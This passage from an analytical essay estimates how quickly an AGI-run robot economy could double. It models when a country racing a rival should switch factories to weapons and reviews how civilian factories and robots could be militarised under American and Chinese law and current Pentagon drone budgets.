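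All these rates apply to an economy already reorganised around heavy industry. Today's economy has many restaurants and hospitals but is short of machine tools, so reaching those rates would take time. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, total American output would double in about five years if the country put 13% of GDP into the automated sector, roughly the share it now invests in all physical capital. If it put in only 0.1%, doubling would take about twelve years. Starting 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only seven years because the automated sector doubles every year, and seven doublings multiply its size by about 130.

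The automated sector making the robots could double every year while national output hardly grew, so a rival that tracked GDP would notice the buildup late. Binder expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time.

The 2017 production methods are also suited to human workers, so redesigning them could raise the maximum growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers removing equipment and services that exist only for people, bringing average plants up to the standard of the best, and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. None of this requires new technology, though construction delays limit growth more as it gets faster.

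In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider automated factories that could copy themselves in two years. If three-quarters of them worked on making more factories, the stock would multiply by 1.75 every two years and double in about two and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years, or even every few months. In *AI 2027*, a fully independent robot economy doubles in about a year, and faster if it can trade with the human one. This estimate rests partly on car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. That is weak evidence at best, since a car is much easier to make than a car factory.

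The boldest estimate, which relies on biology, comes from 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with a researcher who has influenced how AI leaders think about AGI. Its introduction suggests that a machine economy might copy itself every few months, and that even this could be conservative. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex creatures multiply more slowly. Some bacteria double in less than a day, but human populations grow by only about 4% a year in very good conditions. An economy that has to produce computer chips might therefore take years to copy itself.

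Shulman accepted that the pattern is real but attributed much of it to food and learning. Chickens bred for meat grow very large in six weeks when farmers feed them without limit. Children need years to learn what adults know, whereas engineers can copy a trained AI in full. The point about chickens is weaker than the one about copying, because chickens are given their feed, while a machine economy would have to mine its own ore and generate its own power. Binder's method accounts for that mining and power generation, which is a good reason to prefer his slower figure.

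| Source | Basis of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Past surges in demand, with people running the factories | 5–16 months, depending on the type of robot |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Factory output against cost; time for a robot to pay for itself | About 1 year at first |
| Binder | Purchases and equipment of 402 American industries | About 1 year, or under 2 with construction delays |
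| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Factories that copy themselves in two years | About 2.5 years in their example |
| *AI 2027* | Car factories and wartime production | About 1 year |
| 80,000 Hours | Living things | A few months |

The agreement around one year is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting comparing factory output with cost, and the *AI 2027* team write that they basically agree with Forethought's treatment. These forecasters also all assume that AI can operate machines about as well as skilled people can.

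*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how much depends on that assumption. Moravec's paradox is the old observation that some physical skills, such as handling objects, are much harder to automate than calculation. In the paper's worked example, growing computing power automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92. These dates follow from inputs chosen for illustration, so, like *AI 2027*, they are not a forecast. But even if the gap were only a tenth as long, AGI would arrive about eight years before the robots could multiply on their own. Binder replies that hardware is not the obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled work when something competent controls it, and he expects AGI to be competent enough.

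A one-year doubling time therefore depends on robots that can handle objects reliably, and on mines and refineries that can keep up with demand for materials such as copper. Power supply has to grow too, and Binder thinks that without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Governments would also have to issue permits quickly, which Shulman expects at least some to do for profit and military advantage.

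### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries follow the same path, but one starts earlier. If the stock of robots doubles every *D* months, the leader has 2^(*t*/*D*) times its starting stock after *t* months. A follower that starts *L* months later has 2^((*t* − *L*)/*D*). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's stock ÷ follower's stock = 2^(*L*/*D*)

| Lead | 12-month doubling | 6-month doubling | 3-month doubling |
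|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The formula no longer contains the elapsed time *t*, so the ratio stays the same while both countries keep growing at that rate, though the absolute gap doubles each time production does. Binder's remark that a two-year head start means four times the production corresponds to the bottom left of the table. The two-month lead that the American company holds for much of *AI 2027* would mean only about 12% more robots at a 12-month doubling time.

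If growth accelerates, a country can fall further behind in output even if the delay between it and the leader stays the same. Suppose a follower copied everything the leader did exactly six months later. As the doubling time shrank from a year to three months, the leader's output would go from 1.4 times the follower's to 4 times. A lead of 1.4 to 1 would probably not let one country dictate terms to the other, especially if defence had the advantage. A lead of 4 to 1 might, in a war that nuclear weapons did not decide.

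However, the country with the best AI could still be behind in robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If the United States reached AGI six months before China, and each country began building factories the day it got AGI, the first Chinese factories would open nine months to a year before the American ones. AI management might shorten the American delay, and so could refitting car plants.

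The growth rates may also differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. On Binder's figures, a country that reinvested all its output would double its stock every 12 months, while one that consumed half would take 20. The first country's stock would double relative to the second's every 30 months, so if it started with a quarter as much, it would catch up in five years.

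Physical limits would also erode a lead eventually. If both countries ran short of land, energy or materials, the leader would slow down first and the follower would narrow the gap. A lead would matter most if output doubled every three months, but the limits would also arrive soonest. A government might then see a brief period in which it, or its rival, had an overwhelming advantage.

### Factories first or weapons first?

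A country that wants as many weapons as possible by a certain date may build factories first, because they can make weapons later. A simple model shows when it should switch from building factories to making weapons. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the forecasts above.

The country begins with one unit of industrial capacity. It can use its output either to build more capacity or to make weapons, and it can switch freely between the two. A unit of weapons takes as much output to make as a unit of capacity. If the country puts all its output into building capacity, its capacity doubles every *D* months.

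If capacity doubles steadily every *D* months, it grows at a rate of 0.693/*D* per month, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Each unit of capacity therefore makes 0.693/*D* units of goods a month and would take 1.44*D* months to make one unit by itself. Capacity doubles sooner than that because newly built machines help with the work.

Suppose war will begin in *m* months and the country has one unit of output to allocate. It can make one unit of weapons now, or build a factory that will make 0.693*m*/*D* units by the time war begins, where *D* is the doubling time in months. The two are equal when *m* is 1.44*D*, and the factory provides more only if the war is further away than that. In that case, the factory could also build more factories before switching to weapons. So the country should build only factories until 1.44 doubling times before the war, and only weapons after that.

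Calculus gives the same answer. If war comes after *T* months and the country makes weapons for the last *m* of them, its final stock is

*W* = (0.693*m*/*D*) × 2^((*T* − *m*)/*D*)

As *m* increases, the first part rises because the country spends longer making weapons, and the second part falls because the country has had less time to build capacity. *W* is largest where its derivative with respect to *m* is zero, at *m* = *D*/0.693, or 1.44*D*. The final stock is then 2^(*T*/*D*) divided by 2.718. A country that makes weapons from the first day ends with a stock of 0.693*T*/*D*.

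For a war 36 months away, in units of initial capacity:

| Doubling time | Best month to switch to weapons | Weapons if it arms at once | Weapons if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 19 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 27 | 4.2 | 23.5 |

If output doubles every two years, the country should start making weapons almost immediately. If it doubles every 12 months, building factories first yields about 40% more weapons. If it doubles every six months, building factories first yields more than five times as many, so a government that spent the first year stockpiling weapons would give up most of the weapons it could have built.

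This weakens the claim that AGI would lead immediately to mass production of military robots. Very fast growth would give a rival the most to fear, but it would also give a government the most reason to postpone its own weapons orders. Arming immediately makes more sense if growth is slow or if leaders expect war soon, which means within about 17 months if the doubling time is 12 months. Otherwise, early in a race, the two countries would mainly build factories, mines and power stations, which could still alarm a rival.

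### What changes the answer

In the model, everyone knows when the war will start, but no government knows this in reality. Suppose war is equally likely to come after 12 months or after 36, and capacity doubles every 12 months. A country that starts building weapons at once has 0.7 units if war comes early and 2.1 if it comes late, an average of 1.4. A country that builds factories until month 19 has nothing if war comes early and 2.9 units if it comes late, an average of 1.5. Waiting gives a slightly higher average, but few leaders would accept an even chance of having no new weapons when war broke out.

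When a country should start ordering weapons also depends on its rival. If the rival makes weapons from the first day while the country builds factories, the rival will have more new weapons until about month 28, whether capacity doubles every 12 months or every 6. It could use that time to attack or make demands before the country's larger industry switches to weapons. This risk is probably the best reason to order weapons early, and it is greater if the rival thinks in terms of preventive war.

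Factories also need protection. They are large, they can't move, and an attacker who destroys one also destroys everything it would have built. A country that put all its output into building more factories would give its rival valuable, poorly defended targets. It would want interceptors and guards from the start, even if it put off mass-producing other weapons.

Construction delays also favour earlier orders. If a factory takes six months to open, construction has to start about six months sooner for the factory to repay its cost before the war. A real plant also can't switch from machine tools to missiles immediately. A government would want some weapons lines running early to find the faults and train the AI that manages them.

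Other omitted factors favour delay, most importantly that weapons become obsolete. With AI engineers constantly improving designs, a robot built in the first year might be of little use by the third. Suppose weapons lose half their value every year and capacity doubles every 12 months. If war comes after 36 months, a country that arms at once has the equivalent of 0.9 units of up-to-date weapons, while one that waits until 12 months before the war has 2.0. Waiting therefore gives a country more than twice as many up-to-date weapons, compared with 1.4 times as many when weapons keep their value.

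The model also counts only the weapons that exist when war begins, but in a long war, later production would matter too. At a 12-month doubling time, the country that waited to arm enters the war with 2.9 times as much production capacity as the one that armed at once. It can then replace its losses almost three times as fast, provided its factories survive the opening attacks.

A government can also build weapons and factories at the same time. Suppose it spends a fifth of its output on weapons from the start, then switches entirely to weapons at the usual time, 1.44 doubling times before the war. With a 12-month doubling time, it ends up with 2.7 units of weapons instead of 2.9, a loss of only 8%, and it has some weapons if war comes early. With a 6-month doubling time, it ends up with 15.4 instead of 23.5, a loss of about 35%. The faster industry grows, the more a government has to give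 up for early protection. In *AI 2027*, both governments follow a mixed policy like this.

Existing arms factories are another reason to expect some weapons orders immediately. In the model, all capacity is interchangeable, but a missile plant or a drone workshop may be of little use for making machine tools, in which case using it for weapons would hardly slow industrial growth. Denain and Rivière note that production of first-person-view drones in the Ukraine war started in small workshops without traditional factory lines and grew to more than two million a year. Drones and interceptors would therefore be natural first orders. Humanoid soldiers or heavy armoured robots could wait, because they would compete with the factories for motors, metal and machine tools.

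## How easily could civilian factories and robots be turned to military use?

A government that builds factories before weapons is counting on being able to switch them to military use later. How fast it could do that depends on what it has to change. It can retool a car factory to make military robots. It can refit finished robots, for instance by giving warehouse machines armour, better radios or guns. Or it can reassign robots by changing only their software and orders.

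Retooling a factory takes months or years. Refitting a machine might take a day once the extra parts exist, and reassigning one might take an afternoon. But quick conversions change little about the machine, so it can do fewer military jobs.

### What has to change

| | Retool a factory | Refit a robot | Reassign a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Part of the new design | Add thermal and night cameras | No change |
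| Protection | Part of the new design | Add plates and seals | No change |
| Communications | Part of the new design | Add radios that resist jamming | New passwords and encryption |
| Weapons | Fit on the line, if available | Add mounts and aiming equipment | None |
| Maintenance | New spare parts | Workshops near the front | Existing depots |
| Training data | Needed for the new design | Needed for battlefields and added weight | Needed for the new tasks |
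| Command | Military from the start | Passes from owner to army | Passes from owner to army |
| What can stay | Buildings, power supply, many machines and suppliers | Actuators, batteries, motors, most chips | All the hardware |

Actuators, the motorised joints that move a robot, work the same way in a warehouse and a trench. Different military robots may share actuators, batteries and sensors, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus.

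A civilian robot adapted for military use would mostly need changes to the parts that keep it working while an enemy tries to stop it. A warehouse robot works on a flat floor, with good light and a steady wireless connection. Near a front line it would face mud, smoke, jamming and attempts to deceive it. A robot with a gun also has to absorb the recoil and aim accurately.

A shortage of one military part could delay the whole conversion. As an invented example, suppose a country wanted to refit 10 million work robots, each needing 20 hours of labour and a jam-resistant radio. A hundred thousand robots working 20 hours a day could do the labour in 100 days. But if factories made only 100,000 of the radios a month, the job would take more than eight years. So a country with a huge stock of civilian robots might still field few that could fight.

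### Detroit in the Second World War

The main precedent is the American car industry's switch to military production in World War II. President Roosevelt created the Office of Production Management in January 1941 to coordinate military orders, but carmakers still built more than three million cars that year. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December, the government ended civilian car production, and the last cars left the lines in February 1942. A new agency, the War Production Board, decided which orders came first and could keep scarce metals out of civilian goods. Another agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, paid for factories and leased them to companies, so the companies didn't have to risk their own money on demand that would end with the war.

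American factories built roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output tripled from 1940 to 1941 but grew only about 12% from 1943 to 1944. Established aircraft companies expanded and built much of the total, while carmakers supplied engines, parts and some complete planes.

The most famous example of converting civilian industry to military production is Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which made B-24 bombers. Ford broke ground on farmland in spring 1941, so it converted its engineers, methods and suppliers rather than a car factory. Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production, aimed for a bomber an hour, which aircraft makers thought preposterous.

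Workers at Ford's Willow Run plant completed its first B-24 part two days after Pearl Harbor. Business Insider dates the first flight to 15 May 1942, though other accounts put the first finished plane in September or October. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* reports that the plant assembled just 56 complete planes in 1942 and 37 in January 1943. By March 1944 it was making one every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford museum's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. Ford built 8,685 in all, including 1,893 kits that each contained 80% of a bomber's parts. Trucks carried the kits elsewhere for assembly, according to the museum's history of the factory, *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

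Ford later planned to build 650 planes a month, or one every 45 minutes. With the same working hours, one every 63 minutes is about 460 a month, about twelve times the output of January 1943. Production had therefore doubled about every four months, or a little more slowly if the later rate includes kits. But it took nearly three years from the start of construction to reach 460 a month.

The government's repeated changes to the bomber's design were the worst difficulty. Sorensen's team had divided the plane into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, and had based the building sequence on them. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, Ford's methods needed a fixed design, so each modification made the line slow and expensive to change. Critics nicknamed the plant "Will it Run". The Army Air Forces eventually let factories build planes in batches to a fixed design, and made many later changes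 at separate centres.

Willow Run had mastered building B-24s just as the air force needed fewer of them. Soon after the plant built its 6,000th plane in September 1944, the government cut its order sharply because the air force needed the newer B-29 for the war against Japan, and other plants built that plane.

General Motors converted car plants to build aircraft. Early in 1942 it grouped five East Coast plants into a new division to build naval planes designed by Grumman, and the division's first Wildcat fighter flew about eight months later. The Wildcat was much smaller and simpler than the B-24 bomber. A government in a hurry to build military robots would likewise do better to start with a small robot that already works than with an ambitious new one.

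### What AI could speed up

Kokotajlo guesses that AI managers would bring a fivefold speed-up. Applied to all 35 months at Willow Run, that would cut the time to seven months. But managers can't speed up everything. If half of the 35 months had been spent waiting for things they couldn't hurry, the total would fall only to 21 months.

AI looks well suited to reducing some of Ford's delays. It could have divided the bomber into sections for assembly and planned the line in days, then replanned it after each modification. More than 42,000 people worked at the plant, and AI could have coached the newcomers through every task. It could also have spotted missing parts before the line stopped.

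It would still have had to wait for concrete to set and for toolmakers to deliver machines, unless it also ran the toolmakers. Endurance tests also take time, because some faults appear only after hundreds of hours of use.

AI might make the problem of design changes worse, because engineers who can improve a robot every week will want to change the production line every week. Reprogrammable arms make that easier than it was in 1943, since an arm can weld a new shape after a software change, but a press still needs a new die to stamp one. Ukraine has shortened its drone design cycles to weeks, Urbanski notes, while car plants have tooling for models that stay in production for several years.

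### From cars to robots

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company with superintelligence would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make various kinds of robots. He reasons that robots and cars probably need similar materials and components, and that the world already makes millions of cars a year.

Car factories could switch to making some kinds of military robots more easily than others. Electric cars and robots both need batteries, motors, power electronics, cameras and a lot of wiring. But humanoids also need dozens of small, precise joints, which car plants don't make, and their makers would have little use for the giant presses and paint shops that take up much of a car factory. A humanoid maker that converted a car plant would mainly gain the building, the electricity connection, the workers and the suppliers. A maker of driverless trucks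 could use nearly everything, so the first military robots from a car plant would probably have wheels.

When Rodriguez suggested that regulation would slow conversion, Kokotajlo replied that the wartime examples already account for this. But those examples reflect the delays in a country at war, whose government was paying for factories and had stopped car production. They are much weaker evidence of how fast companies would convert in peacetime, before leaders were willing to take such steps.

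In April 2026, while the Iran war was using up American munitions, Pentagon officials were asking GM and Ford whether they could switch some assembly lines and staff to making missiles, drones and other equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Wants GM, Ford To Build Weapons As Iran War Drains Stockpiles*. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Urges Ford Motor Company to Build Weapons* reported that the obstacles included contracting requirements and bidding processes.

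By late November, the Pentagon's talks with GM and Ford were about drone parts. The talks were still preliminary, and profit margins were a sticking point, according to *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford* (Betz, 2026). *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026) adds that no one had signed a deal and that neither carmaker would assemble complete drones. The companies might respond differently to a much larger order or a direct threat to the United States, but a war that drained stockpiles did not produce a Detroit-style conversion in those seven months.

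### Is a robot workforce already a reserve army?

Conversion would be much faster if the robots already existed. *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), by RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological change, argues that any country with enough robots to run its economy also has an enormous standing force. With a software update and the right equipment, a humanoid that stocks shelves could quickly switch to guarding a perimeter or supporting troops. It would need no recruitment or basic training, and a government could send it into danger without risking a citizen's life.

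RethinkX qualifies this heavily. By "army" it means the capacity for one, and it accepts that combat robots would still need weapons, hardening and secure command. Its examples of existing conversions also involved new hardware. The US Marine Corps has tested four-legged robots with remote weapons and an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China's military showed a robot dog with a rifle at an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. These examples are evidence that armies can refit robots, but not that a software update alone can make a civilian robot fit for combat.

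Most work robots would make poor weapons. A humanoid is about as easy to hit as a person and can't fly. At $100,000, the price Davidson and Hadshar use in their payback estimate, it would cost about as much as 33 attack drones at $3,000 each. Urbanski expects four-legged robots, aircraft and boats to do the fighting, and most other military robots to scout, clear mines and haul supplies.

A government that sends its existing robots to the front doesn't have to buy them, but it loses the work they were doing. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, one robot does $240,000 worth of work a year, so sending a million of them would cost $240 billion a year in lost output, even if they all survived. Many would have been making the drones and spare parts the army needed. Countries that call up human reservists face the same trade-off, but it would be more severe for a country whose robots also build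 its robots.

Civilian robots could be valuable immediately in military support work. Modern armies need large numbers of people to move fuel and ammunition, repair vehicles and build roads, shelters and runways. A construction robot needs no weapon and hardly any new software to fill a crater at an airbase. In a war over Taiwan, either side might gain more from robots that kept its ports and runways open than from the same number of robots with rifles.

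The Pentagon already has a civilian reserve for transport, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. American airlines promise to provide planes in an emergency in return for government business in peacetime. The Pentagon called on some of them during the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. The planes carry people and cargo and are not expected to fight. With a similar contract, an army could have a large reserve of construction and delivery robots without taking anyone's property.

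Today's robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks, according to a Stanford count that Urbanski cites. The reserve-army argument therefore assumes that AGI will have made robots good at ordinary work. A robot that can handle a building site is already fit for many jobs behind a front line.

### What American law allows

The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts needed for national defence. Title III lets him offer loans, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. Before using Title I, he must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

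These powers are better suited to speeding up a factory than to changing what it makes. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply. In March 2020 President Trump ordered the government to use the Defense Production Act to make GM produce ventilators. GM was already preparing to do so with Ventec, a small company that had a working design, and GM delivered 30,000 by the start of September. This suggests that conversion can take only months when the product is small, the design is ready and the company is willing.

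The original Defense Production Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The president therefore can't use the Act to take privately owned robots from a warehouse. However, the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over plants that refuse defence orders, and Congress could restore the requisition power in a crisis.

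Neither government orders nor money can immediately create missing industrial capacity. In October 2026, Trump used the Defense Production Act to spend $150 million on raising fuel production. In CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, the oil analyst Tom Kloza said that American refineries had no spare capacity, so output could not rise whatever politicians wanted. A government that ordered robots from industries already working at full capacity would have the same problem.

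CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump also invoked the Act in June over limits on munitions production. The Act lets competing munitions makers coordinate with less risk of breaking antitrust law, including by sharing supply chain information, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. This might help rival robot makers agree on common batteries or joints.

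The Defense Production Act's main powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, but the August draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). It generally bars the Pentagon from using the stopgap money to start programmes or increase production rates, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. The Act's antitrust provision has no expiry date, according to the list in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

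A bill to renew the Act for five years would limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April. In a race with China, this limit might not constrain the president much, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

### What Chinese law allows

China's government has wider powers over property. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can order mobilisation when it sees a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. The authorities may then requisition civilian equipment and facilities that the armed forces need, and owners must comply. The law also provides for switching factories to military products. It promises compensation and exempts homes and everyday necessities, but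 no exemption obviously covers a company's robots.

Military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s, aims to let civilian companies and the armed forces share technology, suppliers and production before any mobilisation order. Urbanski, drawing on an analysis in War on the Rocks, describes a system of incentives, certificates and purchasing platforms that turns commercial technology firms into army suppliers. He counts Unitree, one of the largest makers of humanoid robots, among these firms. RethinkX reports that Unitree calls military modifications of its four-legged robots unauthorised and does not support lethal use. Both accounts could be true if armies buy ordinary robots and add the weapons themselves.

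In 2015, China approved technical standards meant to make new civilian ships suitable for military use in an emergency. Similar standards for robots could require attachment points, spare power connections and replaceable radios. These features would add little to the price of each robot and save a lot of work in refitting it for military use.

Urbanski repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could produce nearly a billion armed drones a year on command. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, so China would have to make roughly sixty times that number, plus a warhead for each drone. AI-run industry might eventually reach such numbers, but it would have to build a great deal of new capacity first.

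### What would still separate civil from military

Motors, batteries, chips and factory skills already serve both civilian and military markets, and AGI would make them easier to move between the two. China makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators, by Urbanski's figures, which complicates conversion for the United States. From 1 January 2027, American law bans the Pentagon from buying rare-earth magnets and printed circuit boards from China, according to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article. The ban could keep the military from buying many civilian robots or their parts unless the government made exceptions. In an emergency, the government would have a strong reason to do so, because China could not withhold the magnets in robots already in the country.

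In transport, repair and construction, there would be almost no distinction between civilian and military robots. A robot that unloads lorries can unload them for an army the same day. A count of robots built or refitted for military use would miss it, so inspectors would have to check who was giving it orders.

Civilian factories and robots are harder to convert for combat than for other military uses, partly because combat needs explosives. A car plant can make the body of an attack drone but not the warhead, and civilian robots use no ammunition. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request suggests where it expects shortages. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act projects, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for producing missiles and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI could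 help design and run explosives plants, but a country would mostly have to build them rather than convert existing factories.

The shortage of battlefield training data may not last as long. Urbanski suggests that China could get data from Russia's drone war, because Russia needs Chinese components. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to learn from as little data as people do. If so, a robot might need only brief practice with its new equipment.

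Companies would keep control of their robots only as long as governments respected their ownership. American companies could refuse to hand over their robots unless Congress changed the law, while Chinese companies would have much less room to refuse once Beijing ordered mobilisation. American planners might therefore count China's civilian robots as part of its army, even while they were still doing civilian work. That would overestimate the force that could attack on the first day of a war, but perhaps not the force that could keep an army supplied for a year.

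## What do the United States and China do today?

Neither the United States nor China has enough capable robots yet to count as a reserve army, but both governments are buying or testing military robots. This is weak evidence of a coming build-up, because the war in Ukraine would have persuaded most governments to buy drones even if nobody had worried about AGI.

Drone purchases like today's are weak evidence that the two governments would order robots in huge numbers after AGI, as an invented example shows. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that they would at 50%. She expects a 90% chance of seeing such drone purchases if they would, and a 70% chance if they would not. Seeing the purchases should then raise her estimate to only 56%, which is 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.7. It would be stronger evidence if a government enlarged an order because its rival was opening factories. If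 she gave that a 40% chance in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, seeing it would raise her estimate from 50% to 80%.

So it matters less how many machines the two governments buy than why they buy them, and what stops them from buying more.

### Industrial starting points

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Chinese factories installed 295,000 of them, almost nine times as many as American factories, which installed about 34,000. China has more manufacturing than the United States, but far less than nine times as much.

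If robot production doubled every 12 months, a country would need a head start of about three years to make up a nine-to-one gap. If it doubled every six months, 19 months would be enough. These figures probably overstate the American handicap. The United States buys most of its industrial robots from Japan and Europe, and installations measure a country's demand for robots better than its ability to make them.

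The gap is wider in humanoids, but the numbers are tiny. Chinese companies shipped about 95% of humanoids in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate in The Indian Express' *From dance floor to war*, a Reuters investigation from September 2026. That would be roughly 15,000 of the 16,000 or so made that year. US military funding contributed a little to this lead, since the Chinese company Unitree based its best-selling robot dogs on innovations that the military had financed.

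China says these machines are for civilian use. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing hoped humanoids would take over many factory tasks (Gulf Today, 2025). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that the government's plan for 2026–2030 includes robotics in a programme to spread AI through manufacturing, and that Chinese authorities have begun to fund sites where robots practise real tasks and generate training data. Those sites could matter more than the current number of robots, because a shortage of practice data is one of the main reasons robots are still clumsy.

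Drones are the only military robots that factories already make in the millions. The US Army's largest announced drone purchase is for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or about 1% of annual world output each year.

China makes 94% of the strongest kind of permanent magnet, according to the International Energy Agency. If the United States began a robot build-up tomorrow, it would have to buy magnets from Chinese suppliers or spend several years building magnet plants.

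### What the Pentagon has asked for

In 2025 the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own section of the budget for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. In April 2026 it asked for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion would go to the Defense Autonomous Working Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had the year before. The office had already absorbed Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones (Breaking Defense, 2026).

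Less than a third of the new money would buy drones. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) breaks down a request of $53.6 billion, which appears to be nearly the same money. The request includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack. The rest would pay for software that lets machines work together, and for staff and institutions.

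Congress has not agreed to most of this. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $53.6 billion for drones within that $350 billion. The regular spending bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the working group.

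The senators objected to the method of payment. They want more drones, and in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they name China first among the threats. But they write that progress depends on steady annual increases and that "none will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone". House appropriators called the Pentagon's plan "risky and uncoordinated".

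In November, President Trump urged the Senate to pass the $350 billion package immediately, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately' On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, was unsure he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Democrats take control of the Senate in the new year. By 23 November, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, was saying that Congress had run out of time and that the final total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

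Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been more confident in October, when he told an Army conference that the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion through reconciliation and would go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. Military Times describes his $50 billion as separate from the $53.6 billion, but both seem to depend on the same stalled package, so they may be largely the same money.

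The deadlock matters less for small drones than for anything larger. The Army expects to get its 340,000 drones for $1 billion, or just under $3,000 each. At that price, the extra $3 billion in the Senate bill would cover a million. A million humanoids at $100,000 each would cost $100 billion, far more than any committee has offered. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones if Congress refuses the package.

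Whether frightened leaders would order weapons early depends partly on how quickly they could agree on funding. American legislators broadly agree about the threat and about drones, but they have spent seven months arguing over which procedure to use to fund the drones. AI-run factories would not shorten that argument, but much cheaper robots might make it unnecessary, because a president could then buy a large force with money Congress had already approved.

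### Trials, orders and machines in service

News reports often confuse robots that an army has tested with those it has ordered or those its soldiers use. The table shows which of these descriptions fits each of the robots that get the most attention.

| | Tried or shown | Ordered | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drone wingmen | Live missile shot, July 2026 | At least 150 by the end of the decade | Still in testing; target of 500 by 2032 |
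| US small drones | Already common in war | About 340,000 over two years | Tens of thousands due in 2026 |
| US humanoids | Army contest with up to 10 finalists | Up to $1.25 million for later contracts | None reported |
| Chinese drone wingmen | Beijing parade, September 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Chinese humanoids | Military institutions are testing them | Tender for one robot, outcome unknown | No armed humanoid found in an operational unit |

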